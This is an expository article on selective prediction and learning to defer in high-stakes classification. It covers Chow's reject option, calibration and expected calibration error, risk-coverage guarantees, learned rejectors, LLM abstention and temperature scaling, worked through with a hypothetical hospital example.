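# Learning to defer and selective prediction in high-stakes classification: theory, calibration and deployment

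## What it means for a classifier to abstain or defer

A classifier is a program that sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories. It might label a scan as showing a tumour or not, or a card payment as fraudulent or genuine. Most classifiers answer every time, even when the answer is little better than a guess. Two lines of machine learning research study systems in which the classifier does not have to answer every case. In selective prediction, the classifier withholds its answer on some cases so that it errs less often on the rest. In learning to defer, developers train a system to decide for each case whether the model or a particular expert should answer. The expert is usually a person, sometimes another model, and may be wrong.

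Selective prediction is much older than learning to defer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970, whose rule was to decline to answer whenever the probability of being right falls below a fixed threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Medicine is the standard motivation for both. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a diagnostic network should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low.

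### Who answers

People and classifiers can divide the work in three ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The model may abstain, an output that Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) write as "don't know" in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. A scan the model does not read then goes onto a pile or to whoever is on duty. In the ranking and triage systems that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) covers, abstaining often means returning to a default ranking or withholding an automated intervention, with no person involved. The calculation leaves out the accuracy of the fallback, whatever it is. This omission matters when the fallback is a person, because a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for a human, as Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI, Meet Human*.

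When a model defers, a known decision-maker handles the case. In the set-up of Madras and colleagues, the model either predicts or outputs PASS, and on a PASS the decision-maker's answer becomes the system's answer. Training can change the model and the rule for passing but not the decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks and may also be biased or inconsistent. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on amelanocytic melanoma, a form without the usual pigment. A model that considered only its own uncertainty would pass all such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that the best rule compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's. The paper's everyday example of dividing work this way is content moderation,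 where an algorithm removes the easily detected material and a team of moderators screens the rest.

In another arrangement, the model only advises, and a person decides every case. Judges and intensive care doctors consult risk scores this way. In the version that Punzi and colleagues call human oversight, a dermatologist sees the image together with the model's verdict and accepts or rejects that verdict. Having a person decide every case takes the most human time, though it can look like the safest choice. People who check a machine all day tend either to accept its answers without scrutiny or to distrust it too much. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies a variant in which the person still decides every case and the system chooses only when to show supporting information, such as a model's prediction. On the premise that advice can make a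 decision worse, the system shows the information where it should reduce the person's errors, within a limit on how often it can be shown.

In some jobs, advice is the only one of the three arrangements that makes sense. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, list medical emergencies, collision detection and aircraft autopilots among the situations where abstaining or deferring would do harm. In other jobs, the same software could be used in any of the three, and its measured performance in one is a poor guide to its performance in the others.

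### A thousand scans

Most classifiers produce a score for every category and return the category with the highest score. That top score serves as the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. A component called the rejector decides whether the model keeps a case or hands it over. The simplest rejector keeps a case if the confidence meets a set threshold and hands it over otherwise.

Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 scans, one model and one radiologist. The model classifies the 800 scans on which its confidence is highest and defers the other 200 to the radiologist.

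| | Scans | Model right | Radiologist right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the model | 800 | 776 | does not read them | 776 |
| Deferred | 200 | 170, had it answered | 180 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 946 | unknown | 956 |

Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is the model's error rate on those cases: 24 errors in 800, or 3%. In symbols, let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model keeps case $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

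$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell \cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all cases. The two quantities pull against each other. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk and always costs coverage, and a plot of one against the other, the risk-coverage curve, is the usual portrait of a selective classifier. At one end of the curve the model answers everything. At the other it answers nothing, never errs and does no work.

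Neither number reflects how accurately the 200 deferred scans are read. Selective risk would still be 3% if the radiologist got every one of them wrong. Deferral should therefore be judged by system accuracy, the share of all cases that the model and expert together decide correctly. In this example, system accuracy is 956 out of 1,000, or 95.6%, compared with 94.6% for the model alone. Having a specialist read 200 scans gives the hospital ten more correct readings, or one for every 20 scans deferred.

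The table doesn't show whether the system also beats the radiologist working alone, because nobody has measured the radiologist's accuracy on the 800 easy scans. A radiologist who would get more than 776 of those right would beat the system by working alone, given enough time to read every scan.

### Calibration

Choosing the 200 scans with the lowest confidence requires only that the scores rank the scans sensibly. Judging whether the radiologist would do better on a given scan also requires that a score of 0.85 correspond to being right 85% of the time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Dividing every probability from their ovarian-tumour model by 100 keeps the patients in the same order but puts a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for major surgery.

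A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each made with confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right and overconfident if only four are. In the hospital example, the model would have been right on 85% of the deferred scans. If its average confidence on them had been 97%, a rule that compared its confidence with the radiologist's 90% accuracy would have left most of those scans to the model, and the gain of ten would have shrunk or vanished.

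The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE: the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

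Pavlovic works this through for nine pictures of cats, dogs and toads and five equal bins, two of which stay empty.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of about 0.104, but this figure depends on the bins. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give an ECE of roughly 0.18, if a prediction on a boundary goes into the lower bin. Because ECE is an average, it can also be small even when one range of confidence has a large gap. For applications with little tolerance for error, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.2 in the table above).

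A model can have an ECE of zero and still be useless for abstention. Pavlovic describes a model that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7, on a set where 70% of the pictures are cats. The hospital's equivalent would be a model that gave every scan a confidence of 94.6%. Its average confidence would match its accuracy, but a rejector couldn't use it to decide which scans to defer because every scan would have the same score.

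### What has to hold for the sum to come out

The step from 94.6% to 95.6% rests on four assumptions that the arithmetic leaves out.

The confidence scores have to pick out the right 200 scans. If they carried no information, the rejector would in effect draw 200 scans at random, and the model would have been right on about 189 of them. If the radiologist were still right on only 90%, the system's accuracy would be 93.7%, almost a point lower than the model's alone. An ideal ranking would place every wrong answer below every right one, but Geifman and El-Yaniv say that one cannot expect this. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) counts ranking error as a separate source of lost performance, alongside noise in the data and the limits of the model itself. Real scores fall between the random draw and the ideal ranking, and the benefit of deferral depends on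 how close they come to the ideal.

The example also assumes that the radiologist's accuracy is known and stays at 90%. The break-even point is 170 correct readings out of 200, and a radiologist who gets only 160 right lowers the system's accuracy to 93.6%. An estimate based on the radiologist's ordinary past work could easily be off by that much, because the model selects difficult scans to defer. Accuracy may also vary, since Ruggieri and Pugnana describe the human expert in this setting as a "possibly inconsistent black box".

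The calculation also assumes that the handover does not affect the radiologist's reading. A scan labelled "the model was unsure" may get a closer or more anxious look than the same scan in the normal pile. When Ruggieri and Pugnana surveyed the field, they knew of only one study of how selective prediction affects the people who take over its deferred cases, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022. It found that people did better when the system told them it was deferring but withheld its own prediction. So the wording of the handover can change the number that the calculation holds fixed. For advisory systems, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) argues that abstaining at the right times is necessary but not sufficient, because users must also stay receptive to the advice they do get.

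Finally, the radiologist needs time to read all 200 scans. If there is time for only half, and the model's answers are used for the rest, the gain falls from ten scans to about five. If the radiologist rushes through all 200 and their accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, the gain falls to zero.

### Errors of unequal weight

In medicine, errors are almost never equally harmful, though the discussion so far has counted them as if they were. Van Calster and colleagues consider women due for surgery on an ovarian tumour. A model estimates the probability that the tumour is malignant, and the surgeon chooses between an advanced and a conservative operation. A common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery once the probability reaches 10%. At probability $p$, the expected benefit of advanced surgery is $p$ times the value of treating a cancer properly, and the expected harm is $1-p$ times the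 harm of an unnecessary major operation. The two balance at $p = 0.1$ only if the value of treating a cancer properly is nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries put the threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, so this ratio is open to dispute, but none of them weights the two errors equally.

Plain accuracy gives missed cancers and false alarms equal weight, which can produce absurd results when disease is rare. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) followed 32,980 women in the Dutch screening programme, of whom 256 (7.8 per 1,000) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. A program that called every scan normal would have been 99.2% accurate and missed every cancer. The radiologists recalled 769 women and found 210 cancers among them. If their 559 false alarms and the 46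 cancers that came to light later are counted as errors, their accuracy was 98.2%, lower than that of the program that found no cancers.

The same thing can happen when a model defers to a person. In the example of the 200 deferred scans, the model would have made 30 errors and the radiologist makes 20. Suppose all 30 of the model's errors were false alarms, while the radiologist's were 15 false alarms and five missed tumours. If a missed tumour weighs nine times as much as a false alarm, deferral raises the weighted harm from 30 to 60 even though it also raises system accuracy by one percentage point. Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite work by Jones and colleagues in which abstention improved overall accuracy but widened the gaps between social groups.

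The 24 errors among the kept scans need the closest attention, because the model was highly confident on those scans and no radiologist looks at them. The selective risk would be 3% whether all 24 were missed tumours or false alarms, which a follow-up test would soon correct.

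## The reject option and guarantees on error, 1957 to 2026

The hypothetical hospital deferred 200 of its 1,000 scans, but that number was arbitrary. In a 1957 paper on character recognition, C. K. Chow gave a way to choose by assigning a penalty to a rejection and comparing it with the penalty for an error.

### The price of a rejection

Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer nothing and a rejection $c$. Let $p_k(x)$ be the true probability that case $x$ belongs to category $k$. Answering $k$ then has an expected cost of $1 - p_k(x)$, so the cheapest answer is the most probable category. Rejecting costs $c$ whatever the case looks like. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as rejecting when

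$$1 - \max_k p_k(x) \le c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \max_k p_k(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

With $c = 0.1$, the classifier answers only if the top probability is at least 0.9. If the top probability for a scan is 0.93, answering has an expected loss of 0.07, which is less than the 0.1 for rejecting. At 0.84, the expected loss of answering is 0.16, so the hospital does better to reject. With only two categories, the top probability can't fall below 0.5, so rejecting is never worthwhile when $c$ is greater than 0.5.

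In the hospital, $c$ is roughly the radiologist's error rate plus the value of the reading time, measured in errors. If the reading time is given no value, $c = 0.1$ for a radiologist who misreads 10% of the deferred scans. Chow's $c$ is the same for every case, but a radiologist may be much better at some scans than at others.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how errors and rejections trade against each other. Suppose $c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.12. The classifier now also answers the cases whose chance of error lies between 10% and 12%. If there are 50 of these, the hospital saves 50 rejections and can expect about 5.5 more errors. At any point on the trade-off, one fewer rejection costs about $c$ extra errors. Adding up these steps from zero gives the overall error rate:

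$$E(c) = -\int_0^c t \, dR(t)$$

where $R(t)$ is the share of cases that the classifier rejects when a rejection costs $t$. If the probabilities are right, a hospital can calculate its error rate by counting rejections, without learning a single true diagnosis. If the model is overconfident, the same calculation is dangerous. An overconfident model rejects few cases, and the formula turns those few rejections into a reassuringly low error rate.

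The error rate on the cases the model keeps will be lower than $c$, because $c$ limits the chance of error on the least certain of those cases and the error rate is an average over all of them. In the hospital example, the selective risk can be 3% even if the least certain scan the model keeps has a 10% chance of being wrong.

Chow's rule is optimal when the true probabilities are known, but real classifiers only estimate them. If the estimates are too high for one category and accurate for another, a single threshold allows a higher risk of error in the first, and a separate threshold for each category can do better.

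Another problem is that often nobody can specify $c$. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of choosing it for disengaging a car's autopilot. The alternative is to fix a target for the selective risk and answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that this leads to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which orders cases by their probability of error and rejects those above a cutoff, with a random choice among cases exactly at the cutoff if necessary. So a hospital that can't specify $c$ can still use Chow's ordering, but it has to find the cutoff some other way.

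### Answering without error

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the extreme case, in which the target error rate is zero. They asked when a classifier that must never be wrong can still answer some guaranteed share of cases.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's main assumption is that the data contain no noise, meaning that some rule in a known set of candidate rules labels every case correctly. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a blood marker exceeds some unknown cut-off. In the training data, the highest healthy reading is 4.1 and the lowest diseased reading is 4.6, so every cut-off between them fits the data. These cut-offs all classify a patient at 3.0 as healthy and a patient at 5.0 as ill, but they give different answers for a patient at 4.3. A classifier that answers only when all the rules that fit the training data give the same answer can't make a mistake, because the true rule is one of them.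 El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero error can answer more cases.

They also prove how many cases this strategy will answer. With a finite set $F$ of candidate rules and $m$ training cases, the coverage $\Phi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Phi \ge 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F| \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

If there are fewer possible inputs than rules, the number of inputs replaces the number of rules, $|F|$, in the formula. For 100 rules, 1,000 training cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula guarantees coverage of 92.8%. With 10,000 training cases it guarantees 99.3%, but with 1,000 rules and 1,000 cases it guarantees only 30%. The number of rules enters the formula directly, while in ordinary learning without abstention only its logarithm matters. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that this dependence on the number of rules can't be improved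 by more than a constant factor.

For infinite sets of rules, the guarantee can fail. Their counterexample uses straight lines to separate two classes of points that lie on two facing arcs in a plane. However large the training set, the region where all the lines consistent with it agree touches the arcs only at isolated points, so the classifier rejects practically every new case. On more favorable data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, linear classifiers can reach useful coverage. Deciding whether to reject a case also takes little computation. The classifier adds the case to the training data first with one label and then with the other, and rejects it if a line can separate the classes both times.

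Medical data seldom satisfy the no-noise assumption, since two patients with indistinguishable scans can have different diagnoses. For noisy data, El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* aims only to match the best rule in the set on the cases that the classifier answers. Under a condition on the noise, the share of rejected cases shrinks as the training data grow. However, the strategy requires a computationally hard search, and the classifier can still make many errors if the best rule in the set is poor.

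### A threshold with a guarantee

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv gave up on designing the classifier and the rejector together. They took a neural network that somebody had already trained and asked only where to put the threshold on its confidence. Their method needs a target error rate $r^*$, a permitted chance of failure $\delta$ and $m$ labelled validation cases that played no part in training. It then runs as follows:

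1. Sort the validation cases by the network's confidence.
2. Place the threshold at the middle case and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate of such cases.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise raise it.
5. Repeat within the remaining half of the range, about $\log_2 m$ times in all, and return the final threshold with its bound.

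The third step is needed because a low error count may be luck. If the threshold accepts $n$ validation cases and $e$ of them are wrong, the bound is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors when the true error rate is $b$. If the true rate were higher than the solution for $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be less than $\delta$.

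Suppose a threshold accepts 500 validation cases and the model misclassifies 5 of them. The natural estimate of the error rate is 1%. With $\delta = 0.05$, the equation gives an upper bound of about 2.1%, so a hospital that had promised an error rate below 2% could not use this threshold yet.

That bound holds for one threshold chosen in advance. If a developer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, that result is more likely than the others to be due to luck. With 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of a false assurance, the chance of at least one is 64%. Thresholds tested on the same data accept overlapping sets of cases, so the real figure is lower by an unknown amount. The standard correction divides $\delta$ by the number of attempts. Geifman and El-Yaniv's search tries only about $\log_2 m$ thresholds for $m$ validation cases, or about 10 for 1,000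 cases. Each bound then uses $\delta = 0.005$, and 5 errors in 500 cases gives a bound of about 2.8%. Testing 500 thresholds would raise the bound to about 3.9% for the same number of errors.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with $\delta = 0.001$. The VGG-16 network could answer 53.5% of the test images with a guaranteed error of at most 2%, and the newer ResNet-50 could answer 59.4%. An answer counted as right if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, coverage at the same 2% target was 23% for VGG-16 and 26% for ResNet-50. The networks are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the method is hardly out of date.

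Unlike Chow's rule, the method doesn't need calibrated scores, because it measures the error rate on labelled validation data. But if the scores rank the inputs poorly, the method has to reject more of them to meet the same error limit. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, ranking by the network's highest output (softmax response) left about 10% of first guesses wrong. A more elaborate score, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies, left more than 20% wrong.

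Showing that an error rate is very low takes a lot of labelled data. For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the model needs 299 accepted cases without a single error, and for 0.1% it needs almost 3,000. The guarantee also combines false positives and false negatives into one error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv left separate control of the two to future work, which is a serious gap for screening. To have the same confidence that the model misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital would need 299 cancers among the scans the model accepted. At the Dutch screening programme's rate of 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means following more than 38,000 women, even if the model accepted every scan and missed no cancers.

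### Teaching the network to reject

Geifman and El-Yaniv expected that training the classifier and the rejector together would work better, and they published *SelectiveNet* (2019). The network has a shared body and three outputs. One output predicts the category. Another gives a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers only if this number exceeds 0.5. Training rewards accuracy on the cases that the network selects and penalises it for selecting fewer than a target share. The third output predicts the category for every training case and is used only during training. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that without this output, the shared body would be trained mostly on the easy cases and overfit to them.

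*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes its training objective from betting on horses. The network divides a stake of 1 among the categories and may keep some of it in reserve. If it bets $b_y$ on the true category $y$ and reserves $b_0$, it ends up with $o\,b_y + b_0$, where $o$ is the payoff, and training maximises the logarithm of this sum. The payoff has to lie between 1 and the number of categories, because the best policy is to reserve everything below that range and nothing above it. The reserve $b_0$ is the rejection score.

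Suppose there are ten categories, the payoff is 2, and a case's top category has probability 0.9, with the rest spread evenly over the others. The network should learn to bet 0.8 on the top category and reserve 0.2. If the top probability is 0.6, it should bet 0.2 and reserve 0.8. Each reserve is twice the probability that the top category is wrong, so sorting by the reserve gives the same order as sorting by the top probability. Liu and colleagues knew that the best rejection score can be calculated from the probabilities without training for it, but they argued that the real benefit of their objective was a better internal representation of the images.

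*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collected the published error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and added those of its own method. The method feeds the model's predictions back into its training.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% | 3.37% |
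| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |

Better rejection may explain little of the learned rejectors' apparent advantage. Deep Gamblers leads softmax response by 0.70 points at 90% coverage, but it already leads by 0.67 points at full coverage, where it rejects nothing.

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2023), Feng, Ahmed and colleagues separated the two possible causes by keeping the classifiers that these special methods produce, but selecting cases by the classifiers' ordinary scores instead of the separate rejection outputs. The results improved consistently across data sets and levels of coverage, with no extra computation. They concluded that the special training had produced classifiers that generalise better, but that the rejection mechanisms were worse than the ordinary score. The ordinary score is not necessarily the best one possible, however. *How to fix a broken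 confidence estimator* (2023) found that replacing a trained network's confidence score, without retraining the network, can improve its risk-coverage curve.

The curve itself is the fairest way to compare rejectors. Researchers often reduce it to the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$$

where $r(c)$ is the selective risk at coverage $c$ (here a share of cases, not Chow's cost). It is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The hospital's model, which is wrong on 5.4% of all scans, would score 0.054 if its confidence were random and about 0.0015 if every error ranked below every correct answer. A hospital that has already decided to keep 80% of its scans should look at the risk there, because a model can have the smaller area and still be worse at that point. AURC also mixes the quality of the classifier with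 the quality of the ordering, which is the confusion that Feng and colleagues uncovered.

### Language models that decline to answer

Developers of language models have had much the same argument. Some train the model to say that it doesn't know, while others let it answer every question and withhold the answers that score badly on a separate measure of confidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches at the same coverage, which earlier studies had often failed to do. They note that a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy looks less prone to error than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, though the second might do just as well on its 5% most confident answers.

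Their analysis splits the selective risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate on all questions. $G_{\text{ans}}$ measures how much training improved the answers. It is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers that it made wrong, as a share of the questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ measures how well the model chooses which questions to withhold, and is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. For the hospital, with $r_0$ at 5.4%, coverage at 80%, no change in the model's answers and 30 errors among the 200 deferred scans, the formula gives 6.75% minus 3.75%, the same 3% as before.

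Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that TruthRL's models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was only 59.5% for a simple threshold on the probabilities of the generated words. But it was 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ, and which required no abstention training. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of about 5 percentage points.

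They then trained models only for accuracy and added a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. At matched coverage, this combination had a mean error rate 1.5 points below TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points below those of two other abstention methods. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its narrow average lead came entirely from the one reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. These results don't show that abstention training is useless, but they do give it a stronger baseline to beat.

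The clearer difference is that an external threshold lets a developer choose any coverage without retraining. Changing the reward for abstaining gave less control when Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. By Chow's reasoning, a model should then answer when its chance of being right is at least 75%, 50% or 25%, respectively, so coverage should change substantially. In eight of nine settings, it changed by less than five percentage points.

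### What the newer guarantees promise

External scores for language models are as heuristic as a network's softmax response, so setting the threshold is again a problem. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, solve it much as Geifman and El-Yaniv did. They fix a list of $K$ thresholds in advance, bound the error rate at each one using $\delta/K$, and choose the one with the highest coverage among those whose bounds meet the target. If no bound meets the target, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

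*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) builds on conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible labels large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. These sets can be too large to be useful, so the paper's method first rejects the least confident cases and builds sets only for the rest. One version, SCRC-T, recalculates its thresholds for every new case, while the other, SCRC-I, calculates them once. Both control the average of a loss between 0 and 1, such as a loss that is 1 when the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise.

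| Method | What stays at or below the target | In what sense | Assumption about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate on answered cases | With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the validation sample | Independent draws from one population |
| Dong and Shinnou | Error rate on answered cases | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold meets the target or there is no threshold | Exchangeable cases; the proof uses independent draws |
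| Xu and colleagues, SCRC-T | Average loss of the label sets on accepted cases | On average over calibration samples and new cases; coverage also meets its own target | Exchangeable cases |
| Xu and colleagues, SCRC-I | Average loss of the label sets on accepted cases | With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration sample | Independent draws from one population |

Cases are exchangeable if every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely.

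The third column matters to anyone who relies on one of these methods, because a hospital calibrates once and then keeps using the result. A guarantee that holds on average would allow some hospitals an error rate of 15% as long as others had 5%, whereas one that holds with probability $1-\delta$ limits the chance that a hospital exceeds the target to $\delta$.

A guarantee about label sets is also weaker in practice than one about single answers. Xu and colleagues tested SCRC-I on photographs of the retina that clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. With a target loss of 0.1 and 70% coverage, the sets contained about 2.6 of the five grades on average, so somebody still has to choose among them. The paper recommends a search for smaller sets in practical use, but acknowledges that the theorem for SCRC-T does not cover this search.

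Dong and Shinnou's experiments also depart from their theorem. They try every score in the calibration data as a threshold and use the full $\delta$ each time, citing a procedure called fixed-sequence testing. That procedure normally has to stop at the first threshold that fails, but their published algorithm continues. Their error rates still mostly stay below the target. The exception is the model Vicuna-13B on one set of questions with a 5% target. It yielded a threshold in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. The guarantee counts "no threshold" as a success, so it gives little assurance about the rare threshold that a weak model does produce.

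The choice of bound also affects whether a system has a usable threshold. Dong and Shinnou compare the exact binomial bound with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality. For 5 errors in 500 and $\delta = 0.05$, the simpler formula gives an upper bound of 6.5% on the error rate, while the exact one gives 2.1%. On the trivia questions with a 5% target, the simpler bound yielded no usable threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The exact bound yielded one in every split for four of them.

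All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration data, and a confidence score may give little warning when they don't. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos. A confidence threshold cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4% while the model still answered 63.7% of the questions. When Ortiz showed the model 6 frames of each video instead of up to 18, its median confidence stayed at 0.9. The same threshold still gave an error rate of about 9%, but coverage dropped to 53.7%. No theorem ensures that such a change will lower coverage rather than raise the error rate. A hospital that replaces its scanner therefore has to label a new sample of scans and set the threshold again.

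## When confidence scores mislead: calibration, shift and unequal groups, 2017 to 2026

A hospital can set that threshold by choosing what share of scans the model should answer, which only requires confidence scores that rank the scans sensibly. Alternatively, it can apply Chow's rule, which also requires those scores to be accurate probabilities.

### Order and price

Suppose a model reads six scans and is overconfident about all of them.

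| Scan | Stated confidence | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| E | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.65 |

If the hospital wants the model to answer half of the scans, it gets A, B and C whichever column it sorts by. If a rejection counts as a tenth of an error, the model should answer when its chance of being right is at least 0.9. Using the true chances, it answers A, B and C, for an expected loss of 0.18 from errors plus 0.30 from three rejections, or 0.48. Using the stated confidence, it also answers D and E, and the expected loss rises to 0.64. That is worse than not using the model and rejecting all six scans, which would give a loss of 0.60.

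Recalibrating the scores would fix the costs, but if it preserves their order, it can't improve the choice of scans at a given coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* measures how far a model falls short of a perfect order. With a perfect order, a model with overall accuracy $a$ would make no errors at any coverage up to $a$, and would reach an accuracy of $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. The earlier hospital's model was right on 94.6% of scans, so a perfect order would have left no errors among the 800 it kept. It made 24, a gap of three percentage points. Recalibration that preserves the order can't reduce this gap, and histogram binning can widen it, because it replaces all the scores in a range with a single value and the rejector must then choose among tied cases at random.

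### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85%, while a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53% and was clearly overconfident. Miscalibration grew with network depth and width, although they did not claim to have established the cause.

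Their training curves suggest an explanation. Training minimises a loss that depends on the probability the network gives to the right category. Once a large network classifies almost every training case correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during this phase while the loss on test data rose, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities got worse.

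Their remedy, temperature scaling, has a single parameter. Before a network states probabilities, it produces a raw score $z_k$ for each category $k$. Temperature scaling divides all of these scores by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With two categories and raw scores of 3 and 0, the network's confidence is 95%. Dividing both scores by $T = 1.5$ lowers it to 88%. A developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled cases held back from training. The division doesn't change which category scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. For the 110-layer network, this method cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers, overfitted the held-back cases and raised the ECE to 25.49%.

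Temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases when there are two categories, but it can when there are more, because confidence then also depends on how the raw scores of the other categories are spread. Suppose a model sorts two photographs into ten categories. In the first photograph, one category scores 2 points below the top one and the rest are far behind. In the second, all nine score 4.5 points below the top one. At $T = 1$ the confidences are 88% and 91%, but at $T = 2$ they are 73% and 51%, so the order reverses. In practice, temperature scaling improves the order only slightly. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested three networks on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling improved their ECE but hardly changed the gap to a perfect order. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. The paper also links the order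 to a test in which a second model is trained to predict the first one's errors. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the order can still improve.

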